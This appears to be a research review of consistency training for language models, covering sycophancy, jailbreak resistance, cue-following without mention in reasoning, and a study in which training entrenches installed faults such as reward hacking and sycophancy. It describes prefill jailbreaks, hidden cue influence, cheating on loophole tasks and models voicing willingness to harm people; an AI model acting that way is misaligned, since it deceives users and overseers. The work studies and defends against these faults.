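A model may fail to fix its answer even when it is told exactly what is wrong. To rule out unreliable feedback, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to check each draft against rules such as an exact word count or a list of forbidden words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to satisfy all the rules at once.

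Average success across three task types ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3-1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The best models can therefore act on complete feedback almost perfectly, at least on tasks like these. Among the others, size predicted success poorly. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8% and Qwen3-32B 56.0%. When Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same first drafts, Llama still led each of three others by at least 42 points, so better first drafts did not explain its advantage.

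In failed attempts, models often returned to an earlier draft word for word. Some models also barely responded to the program's feedback. Qwen3-30B-A3B's typical edit left the length unchanged for requests ranging from cutting 10 words to adding 20.

### The model as author and as grader

Critique and revision work only if the model's judgement as a grader adds something to its judgement as an author. Li and colleagues tried to make the two agree by repeatedly fine-tuning Alpaca-30B on only the answers that matched its later verdicts. Fine-tuning without this filter did not make the model more consistent. The filter helped most when the model had different strengths as author and grader. On trivia questions, answers that passed the filter matched the reference answer about ten percentage points more often than those that failed it.

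More rounds did not always help. In one of the six tasks, the model had to change exactly one number on the left side of an equation, such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109, to make the result equal a given target. The table gives percentages for this task.

| Round of fine-tuning | Author and grader agree | Author's answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 44.1 |
| First | 82.4 | 63.1 |
| Second | 96.9 | 62.5 |
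| Third | 97.0 | 47.5 |

By the third round, agreement was nearly perfect and most of the gain in accuracy had disappeared, much as in the collapse of majority-vote training. The grading prompt may explain this, because it covered only whether the new equation was correct and did not include the original. The grader therefore could not tell whether two numbers had been changed instead of one, and an answer that broke the one-change rule could pass the filter and become training data. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation.

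In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Mancoridis and Hitzig asked whether more self-consistent models are safer to use. They tested ten models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each test, a model produced something with a specified property and then judged whether its output had that property. For example, it rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to solve the new question. Some models often failed to choose the option they had just made correct.

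They then compared consistency with errors in a medical data set, where doctors had confirmed mistakes that language models made in realistic cases. For each model $m$ and medical concept $c$, they estimated the share of these mistakes that the model repeated, $Y_{m,c}$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{m,c}] = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}(\beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{m,c} + \beta_2 C_{m,c})$$

$A$ is accuracy on medical exam questions, $C$ is consistency (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), and the inverse logit converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. The estimated value of $\beta_2$ was 1.116. At the same exam accuracy, a rise in consistency from 0.5 to 0.8 is associated with about 40% higher odds of repeating a mistake, since $e^{1.116 \times 0.3} \approx 1.4$.

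The result is surprising, but it comes from differences between only ten models (p = 0.036), and Mancoridis and Hitzig stress that it is not causal. The association also weakened substantially without one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges the result. This test resembles a common medical mistake in the data, where a model gives broadly correct advice but leaves out a warning or a follow-up step. A model that readily approves incomplete work could score as consistent and make more of these mistakes, even if consistency itself does no harm. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a general tendency to approve.

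The association also disappeared within each model ($\beta_2 = 0.147$, p = 0.66). A model's agreement with itself on a medical concept did not predict how likely it was to make mistakes on that concept, so a hospital could not use the score to decide which of the model's answers most needed a doctor's review.

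## Training a model to ignore misleading cues

A model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer. Its reasoning often changes to support the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 answered a multiple-choice question about oil spills. Given only the question, it reasoned that spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants, and chose option A. When the prompt favoured option B, it reasoned that oil can break down and increase the nutrients overall, and chose B.

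Researchers call the plain question the clean prompt and the question with an added cue the wrapped prompt. The cue provides no evidence about oil, so the answer should stay the same. Pres and colleagues write this requirement as $f(g(x)) = f(x)$, where $x$ is the clean prompt, $g$ adds the cue and $f$ maps a prompt to the model's answer.

Both explanations about oil sound sensible alone, and only comparing them shows that something else decided the answer. Chua and colleagues call an explanation faithful if readers can use it to predict correctly what the model will do on related inputs. Anyone who read GPT-3.5's first explanation would expect the model to choose A whatever the user suggested. Comparing the explanations therefore reveals a mismatch between the model's reasoning and its behaviour, even to someone who doesn't know the right answer.

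Models rarely admit to following a cue. Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 responses that gave the answer a cue favoured. For most types of cue, no response mentioned it, and the highest rate for any model and cue was 14%. They measure a cue's influence by the biased reasoning rate:

$$\text{BRR} = P(\text{cued answer} \mid \text{wrapped prompt}) - P(\text{cued answer} \mid \text{clean prompt})$$

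In the tests, the cued answer is always wrong. If a model chooses it 12% of the time on clean prompts and 35% of the time on wrapped ones, the rate is the difference, 23 percentage points.

### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua and colleagues' remedy, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), uses the model's answer to the clean prompt as a pseudo-label for the wrapped one. For the question about oil spills, it works like this:

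1. The model answers the clean prompt. It reasons that spills reduce nutrients and chooses A.
2. A program adds a remark in which the user favours a randomly chosen option, such as B.
3. Fine-tuning trains the model to respond to this wrapped prompt with its reasoning and answer from step 1.

The loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

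where $\theta_0$ are the parameters before training. Nothing in it depends on the ground truth. If the clean answer is wrong, the model learns to give the same wrong answer whatever the user suggests.

Choosing the suggested option at random matters because, if the user's suggestion were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid suggested answers instead of ignoring the suggestion.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such pairs, half with written reasoning and half without. They used only one type of cue, a user's suggested answer, in 64 wordings. They also added 10,000 ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own responses, so that it would not forget how to follow instructions. They trained a control model on its own answers to clean prompts. The table gives biased reasoning rates, in per cent, on tasks the models had not trained on. For "Are you sure?" and the order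 of options, the figures show how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Model must explain a wrong answer attributed to it | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Prompt includes an example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
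| Black squares mark right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| A bet's outcome conflicts with whether it was worth making | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Prompt includes an irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Two options swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the influence of the trained cue by 86% and that of the other eight by an average of 37%. The control accounts for 5 of the 16 points in the 37% reduction, so nearly a third of it came from more training on the model's own answers. The transfer was also uneven, with three cues ("Are you sure?", the wrong example and the black squares) accounting for almost three quarters of the total drop.

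Similarity to the trained cue doesn't explain which other cues lost influence. Black squares look nothing like a user's opinion, the trained cue, yet their influence fell by more than half. Arguments for a wrong answer misled the model almost as much as before, perhaps because it copies their faulty steps. The order of options is harder to address because the prompt contains no misleading text to ignore. BCT also can't train on this cue directly, because options always appear in some order and so no prompt is free of it.

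Varying the wording of the suggestion helped the training generalize to other cues. When Chua and colleagues used a single wording, the average reduction on those cues was only 20%. BCT did not make the model more consistent across paraphrases of a question. The spread of its answers, measured by entropy, was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control.

BCT reduced errors that a human reviewer would struggle to catch. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to wrapped prompts argued coherently for the wrong answer that the cue favoured. BCT lowered this to 15.1%. Accuracy on clean prompts fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, about as much as it did for the control.

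### Matching activations instead of answers

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to jailbreaks, which surround a harmful request with other text to make the model comply when it would normally refuse. The model's refusal of the request alone becomes the desired response to the version with the added text.

They also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal activations from before it starts to answer. They first tested the idea without training, by copying the activations from a clean prompt into the model as it read the wrapped one. Copying them at every layer raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Copying them at a single layer raised it to only 65%.

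ACT trains the model to produce similar activations by itself. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right\|^2\right]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ is the list of activations at token $t$ after layer $l$ when the model reads prompt $p$. The clean activations come from the original model and stay fixed. If the two lists at some point are (1.5, 1.0) and (1.0, 2.0), the squared distance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the loss averages such distances over layers and tokens.

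The average covers only the longest ending that the two prompts share. Suppose the user in a wrapped prompt first says they prefer option A, then asks for the sum of 2 and 2 and lists two options. The opening remark is left out because it has no counterpart in the clean prompt. The question and options appear in both prompts, but their activations differ because the model processes each token using everything before it. By matching these activations, ACT can remove the remark's influence. Irpan and colleagues also tried matching all token positions, but training was less stable.

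If the added text comes last, the shared ending may be only the marker that closes the prompt. ACT then has much less shared text to use, but it still made jailbreaks of this kind succeed less often.

### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Each cell of the next table contains two percentages. The first is how often the model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested, and the second is its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. "Old answers" means fine-tuning on the responses that GPT-3.5 had written for Chua and colleagues.

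| Model | No training | Old answers | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

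Irpan and colleagues conclude that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy equally well. That fits the results on the Gemma models, where both methods gained roughly 10 to 15 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, ACT's gain of 0.7 points could be due to chance, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

The methods differed more on jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues trained on requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. They measured how often attacks succeeded and how often the model answered harmless requests that looked harmful. The table shows each measure as a percentage, averaged over two test sets. Here the "old answers" came from the previous generation of Gemma or Gemini.

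| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 66 | 95 |
| Gemma 3 27B, old answers | 12 | 77 |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 15 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 48 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 58 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, old answers | 13 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 6 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 38 | 88 |

BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT, but it made Gemini refuse many more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues also tried other BCT settings, some of which caused fewer of these refusals but stopped fewer attacks. They expect adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would help, but did not test this. The harmless sets contained only 191 requests in total, so the figures in the last column are rough.

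The two methods also changed the models in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart while making the answers more alike. ACT brought the activations together but barely reduced BCT's loss. Using both on Gemini gave almost the same results as BCT alone.

### Fresh answers and old ones

Irpan and colleagues argue that self-generated training data avoid two kinds of staleness. Stored answers may follow rules that the developer has since changed, or they may come from a weaker model and pass on its weaknesses. With consistency training, developers can generate new answers from the current model.

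The first advantage follows from the design, but the evidence for the second is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost 24 points of MMLU accuracy when it trained on answers from GPT-3.5, a far weaker model. On jailbreaks, training on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped fewer attacks than BCT did, but the resulting model answered more harmless requests. A model only one generation older may not be weak enough for its responses to do much harm.

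Training on fresh answers helps only if the model behaves well on clean prompts, so Irpan and colleagues kept only the requests that the model refused in their clean form. If the model already misbehaves on clean prompts, the training can reinforce the misbehavior, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes.

### Practising on its own responses

BCT's training examples are fresh when training starts, but they don't change as the model does. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) that such offline training leads a model to memorise the surface form of its examples. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem in self-correction, where a model learned to fix the mistakes in its training data but not its own.

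On-policy consistency training (OPCT) uses two copies of the model. At each step, the student, which is the copy in training, responds to the wrapped prompt. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the clean prompt and assigns a probability to each token of the student's response. For token $y_t$, the training signal is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

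where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher, $\tilde{x}$ the wrapped prompt, $x$ the clean one and $y_{<t}$ the response so far. Suppose a user suggests B, the student gives the token "B" a probability of 80%, and the teacher gives it 10%. Then $\delta_t = \ln 0.8 - \ln 0.1 \approx 2.08$, and training makes that token less probable. If the teacher finds a token more probable than the student does, $\delta_t$ is negative and training makes it more probable.

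Han and colleagues trained three open reasoning models with up to 30 billion parameters to resist users' suggestions. On average, the models chose the suggested wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after offline training and 8.1% after OPCT. This result shows that OPCT transfers better than offline training to new questions in the same format as the training questions, but it doesn't show whether OPCT also transfers better to new kinds of cue.

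The jailbreak tests provide more direct evidence about memorisation. Both methods worked about equally well against a fixed set of attacks. When Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, OPCT held up better. The size of the difference is unclear because the offline method resisted 87% of these attacks on average according to the paper's abstract, but about 95% judging by its results section.

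Offline training also harmed other abilities more than OPCT did. When used to reduce sycophancy, it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's scores on science, mathematics and instruction-following by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the original. However, OPCT needs more computation because the student model must generate new responses throughout training.

The same procedure can teach a model to act as if helpful text were present. In one example, a user asks for a recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old child. The student sees only this request, but the teacher also sees a warning that children under two should not eat them uncut. After OPCT, the student mentioned the danger without being shown the warning. On safety facts from areas outside the training data, OPCT did better than offline training for two of three models and about equally well for the third.

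### When matching activations backfires

Some faults develop over a whole conversation, and ACT can make them worse. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B's tendency to write as if distressed when a user keeps rejecting its answers. The researchers gave the model a task and rejected its answers 20 times without saying what was wrong. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which a judge model scored the last response at 5 or more out of 10 for frustration. The last two methods in the table are variants of ACT. One matches what each token attends to, and the other matches the activations inside part of each layer.

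| Training | Open-ended requests | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 89.3 |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4 | 46.7 |
| BCT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ACT | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| Matching attention | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Matching activations within layers | 88.8 | 94.7 |

BCT trained the model on calm responses to the original request, some of which Gemini had rewritten to fit the conversation. This eliminated high frustration on both puzzles and open-ended requests. The activation-level methods made high frustration more common on open-ended requests and changed it little on puzzles.

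Gautam and colleagues explain that the clean prompt contains only the original request, while the wrapped prompt also contains the model's earlier answers and the user's rejections. Most of the text that the activation-level methods try to match therefore has no clean counterpart. BCT avoids this problem because it trains the model on examples of what to write.

An attacker can also write the opening words of the model's response to make it comply. Those words come after the prompt, so they can't affect the prompt's activations, and ACT has no difference to correct. BCT removed the effect of these attacks on both models that Gautam and colleagues tested, but the training also included some ready-made refusals, which may have helped.

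Gautam, Shah and colleagues, in a summary on the forum LessWrong, recommend activation-level methods when the shared text aligns closely, and output-level training when the fault develops in the model's responses. Their sycophancy results support the first recommendation, because matching attention reduced biased reasoning more than BCT did.

Training a model on one kind of pressure may not help it with another. BCT on jailbreaks cut the influence of users' suggestions on Gemma by more than half. BCT on frustration made the model more likely to accept an argument for a wrong answer, raising the biased reasoning rate for that cue by 14.4 points. It also had mixed effects when biographical facts invited the model to adopt the persona of someone like Hitler. The average safety score rose from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before a question, but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when they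 came after. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to cooperate calmly with whatever the user wanted.

### Following a cue without mentioning it

BCT's targets never mention the cue, because the model wrote them without seeing it. Training could therefore teach a model to stop mentioning a cue that still influences it. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers trained both models to resist arguments for wrong answers and tested them with six kinds of cue on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. When a cue still changed an answer, the models mentioned it much less often than before training.

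Their alternative, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning and rewards only the choice of answer. The reward for response $i$ to the wrapped prompt is

$$r_i = -(p_{\text{wrapped}} - p_{\text{clean}})(T_i - p_{\text{wrapped}})$$

where the two values of $p$ are the shares of samples that choose the cued answer, and $T_i$ is 1 if response $i$ chooses it and 0 if not. If the shares are 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. The reasoning can mention the cue without penalty.

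On the five cues not used in training, rate matching reduced Llama's cue following as much as BCT did. For GPT-OSS-20B, it did better than BCT, whose average improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. After rate matching, the models mentioned the cue about as often as before, except that GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less.

After BCT, models may sometimes fail to mention the cue because they chose the cued option by chance, not because they are concealing the cue's influence. The models answered at most a quarter of these questions correctly, so some answers would have switched to the cued option by chance. If training removes most of the cue's real influence, chance switches make up a larger share of the remaining switches, and a model has no reason to mention the cue in those cases. But rate matching reduced the cue's influence on Llama by a similar amount without a similar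 drop in mentions, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Rate matching also doesn't need a clean prompt, because it can pull the rates for several prompts towards their average. In principle, it could therefore train a model to ignore the order of options, which BCT can't do, but Imran and colleagues didn't test this. Training used only 64 questions, but sampled 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 responses in all.

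### Cues worth following

A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence, and a model that ignores every suggestion will miss the useful ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) addresses this problem. In Chua and colleagues' training data, the suggestion pointed to a random option, so the model lost nothing by ignoring it. Irpan and colleagues' suggestions were always wrong, so their models could have gained by avoiding the suggested option. Real users' suggestions are presumably right more often than chance.

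Some evidence suggests that models learn to ignore too much. BCT lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes exactly. The main sycophancy tests can't detect this harm because their cue always favours a wrong answer.

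## When consistency training strengthens bad behaviour

Consistency training takes its targets from the model's own answers, so the model can learn any faults in them. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, David Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested how often this happens. They gave models a known fault, applied seven consistency methods, and measured whether the fault became more or less common.

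A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a fault. Africa and Mani planned 108 of them. One hundred would come from training five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters to show each of four faults, using five random seeds per fault. The other eight would come from two 70-billion-parameter models, with one seed per fault.

### The faults and the methods

For reward hacking, the models learned from about 1,000 examples of cheating on harmless tasks. They were then evaluated on 24 tasks with loopholes, such as choosing between strict and lenient graders or writing code that only had to pass a few known tests.

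Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes the original example, in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code and then said it was willing to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects. Africa and Mani used 3,000 examples of risky financial advice instead. They asked the model 56 open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o rate the answers.

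For the spurious correlation, every restaurant review in the training data that mentioned "ambiance" was positive and every other review was negative. The test reviews broke this pattern. The sycophancy examples were about 20 problems on greatest common divisors in which a user proposed the correct answer and the assistant confirmed it. The test measured how often the models also confirmed wrong answers.

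Each experiment had three phases:

1. Fine-tuning on the faulty examples turned an ordinary model into a model organism.
2. The organism answered new prompts, and a consistency method turned its answers into pseudo-labels.
3. The organism trained on those pseudo-labels and took the test for its fault again.

Five of the methods generate pseudo-labels in this way:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
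- Diverse decoding produces three answers by different procedures, and a separate small model picks the best.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with a step-by-step version or a version in a structured data format.
- Self-refinement has the model revise a draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its one answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of it.

The remaining two, BCT and ACT, skip the second phase and train directly on pairs of clean and wrapped prompts.

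### Which faults grew

The table covers 682 runs. The third column combines all seven methods and all model sizes, and the last two columns give average changes in percentage points for the smaller models.

| Fault | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
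| Spurious correlations | 40.3% | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, had no regular effect on spurious correlations and usually failed to reduce sycophancy. Reward hacking and sycophancy started at almost the same average rate, so the room each had to rise or fall doesn't explain why the results differed. Simple sharpening doesn't explain it either, because a method that only reinforced the most common behaviour should have increased both.

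Africa and Mani report very small p-values for these shares, below 10⁻¹⁰ for sycophancy. Those tests treat every run as independent, but the 174 sycophancy runs started from at most 27 organisms, each of which went through several methods. The direction of the result is credible, but the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

The large effects of BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models. After training, models averaged 26% with BCT and 28% with ACT on MMLU's four-option exam questions, where guessing would score 25%. The label-generating methods averaged about 52%. A model that has lost most of its abilities may cheat less because it can do less, and it would also struggle to correct a user's arithmetic. However, the paper's MMLU scores for individual models don't match these averages, so it is unclear how much ability the models lost.

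### When choosing the best answer amplifies a fault

Africa and Mani also derive a condition under which selection makes a fault worse. Suppose a method draws $k$ independent answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{fault} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the fault. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to show the fault as a random one, and drawing more answers can only keep that probability the same or raise it. If $\eta$ never rises, selection has the opposite effect.

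For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low one, and 60% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic but only 40% of the low-scoring ones are. A random answer is then sycophantic 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers has a high score unless all three are low, which happens one time in eight, so the probability that it is sycophantic is 0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 57.5%. With more candidates, this probability approaches 60%.

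In the experiments, $\eta$ was nearly flat. When diverse decoding scored answers from the reward-hacking version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the share of answers that cheated stayed between 47% and 56% across ten score bands. Selecting high-scoring answers can't move the share that cheat outside that range. Yet diverse decoding reduced reward hacking in the smaller models by an average of 27.7 points, so something other than the choice between answers must have caused most of the reduction.

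Varying the number of candidates led to the same conclusion. Africa and Mani tried three of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B with 1 to 16 candidates per prompt. Reward hacking fell as much, or nearly as much, with one candidate as with more, even though one candidate leaves nothing to select.

### What plain self-training does

As a control, Africa and Mani had the organisms write one answer to each prompt at temperature 0 and trained them on those answers, with no scoring, filtering or revision. In a second control, a separate reward model picked the best of several answers. The table gives average changes in percentage points and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the fault decreased. The two controls have 20 runs per fault, and the middle column has 110 to 125 runs per fault.

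| Fault | Plain self-training | Five label-generating methods | Chosen by a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 (70%) | −9.1 (58%) | −6.2 (65%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 (80%) | −1.8 (61%) | −0.5 (75%) |
| Spurious correlations | +1.2 (40%) | −0.3 (46%) | +1.7 (40%) |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 (30%) | +4.2 (24%) | +1.5 (10%) |

Plain self-training reduced reward hacking about as much as most of the consistency methods did. The main exception among the label-generating methods was diverse decoding, which reduced it by 28.9 points more in matched runs.

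Africa and Mani conclude that the most important factor is how the pseudo-labels as a whole differ from the model's usual output, which they call distributional shift. Their evidence is indirect, and the explanation does not fit well with the tests that used a single candidate, because one sampled answer is by construction close to the model's usual output. Perhaps a little more training of almost any kind weakens a fault that the model has only just learned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found something similar for emergent misalignment, which a small number of good examples seemed to erase almost at once. However, that result depended on superficial features of the training text, and the good examples did not come from the faulty model.

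Africa and Mani also conclude that scoring and selection increase sycophancy, since plain self-training did not increase it on average, but the evidence for this is weaker. Sycophancy fell in similar shares of runs (30% and 24%). In matched comparisons, only multi-view consistency increased sycophancy significantly more than self-training did (by 7.2 points, p = 0.042). Selection also can't be all that these methods add to self-training, because the two label-generating methods with the largest average increases, self-refinement (7.8 points) and self-rewarding (6.0), don't choose between candidates. Diverse decoding does, and it lowered sycophancy by 1.7 points.

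### Brittle and stable faults

Africa and Mani's broader explanation is that consistency training suppresses brittle faults, which change or disappear when the prompt or sampling changes, and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise. Reward hacks varied much more. Some responses repeated the same question to inflate a count, and others tried to guess the test cases.

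To measure this, they compared the pseudo-labels that the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1-Instruct produced for the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two was about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is suggestive, but a difference between two models doesn't show how stable one model's behaviour is when its prompt changes. Problems about common divisors also allow less variety than tasks with many loopholes.

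The results for the largest models complicate the distinction. With the label-generating methods, reward hacking rose in all ten runs on the 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23.0 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22.2 points. Spurious correlations fell in nine runs, and sycophancy rose by an average of 8.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make the same fault brittle in a small model and stable in a large one. They call these results exploratory, and the ten runs for each fault came from only two organisms. Still, a developer can't safely assume that a test on a small model will predict the effect on a large one.

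### Why earlier work found less sycophancy

BCT and ACT increased sycophancy here, but Irpan and colleagues had used the same two methods to reduce it. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually sound, so training extended that sound behaviour to the wrapped prompts. The organisms were already sycophantic and, according to Africa and Mani, often showed this fault on clean prompts too.

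An experiment by Gautam and colleagues supports the general principle. They fine-tuned models on harmful data under a system prompt that described the bad behaviour. The models then behaved well without that system prompt but misbehaved with it. BCT trained them to give the good answers they gave without the system prompt even when it was present, and misbehaviour fell to nearly zero. Like Africa and Mani's models, these had been deliberately trained to have a fault, but the answers BCT used as targets were free of it.

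The same principle may explain why BCT and ACT worked so well on emergent misalignment. Africa and Mani trained those models on questions in which the user offered to take significant risks, and the clean prompts omitted that offer. The answers to the clean prompts may therefore have been safer than the answers to the wrapped ones.

It explains the sycophancy result less well. The clean prompt in the paper's example asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so the answer could be wrong but probably not sycophantic. The loss of general ability, if it was real, might account for some of the increase.

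### Instruction tuning and harmful requests

Label-generating methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and changed it by −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani infer that training on human feedback protects against this effect. But the average increase over all five smaller models was only about 4 points, so nearly all of it came from the base Llama model, and the other three models hardly changed on average. Two of those three, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, are also base models, so the lack of instruction tuning may not explain the increase in Llama.

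Consistency training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with forbidden prompts and where 0 is the safest score, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and 489 of 494 runs showed an increase. The starting score is surprisingly low, given that the group included base models, which have not been trained to refuse. Some of the model organisms may have scored low at first because their answers were too poor to count as help, in which case part of the rise would reflect recovered ability. Even so, a method that reduced the fault it targeted could make a model less safe in another respect.

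For these reasons, Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for harmful behaviour again afterwards, even if the model has had instruction tuning.

### Later evidence

There seems to be no direct replication yet. The closest test is *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026), which applied BCT, ACT and two related methods to ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. All four methods made the models less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion, as one would expect if their clean answers were mostly sound.

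However, the models did not learn to tell good suggestions from bad ones. On questions they got wrong without help, a correct suggestion lost about as much influence as a wrong one. The improvement also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, it always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt in testing, ACT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions.

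The effect of the same experiment's self-training control depended on the model. Fine-tuning Gemma on its own answers to prompts without suggestions reduced its tendency to follow the type of suggestion used in BCT's training by two thirds as much as BCT did. The same control made Llama follow suggestions more. Africa and Mani's finding that self-training leaves sycophancy roughly unchanged may therefore be an average over models that respond differently.

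When Gautam and colleagues used BCT to stop Gemma 3 27B from expressing frustration at repeated rejection, the success rate of jailbreaks against it rose from 49% to 87%. They count this as support for Africa and Mani's paper, but it isn't independent support because Africa co-wrote both papers.

### How far the results reach

Africa and Mani acknowledge that faults installed by fine-tuning may behave differently from those that arise in ordinary development. The training method may matter too, since *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that interpretability findings from models with installed faults depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them.

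Several of the tests also relied on language models as judges. For emergent misalignment, Africa and Mani checked whether the cut-off for counting an answer as bad affected the result. Misalignment fell in at least 96% of 75 runs at every cut-off they tried. That is far above the 72% for all runs, so the 75 runs may not have been typical.

They did not test scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers. They expect scheming to be a coherent, goal-directed fault, and by their account consistency training strengthens such faults.
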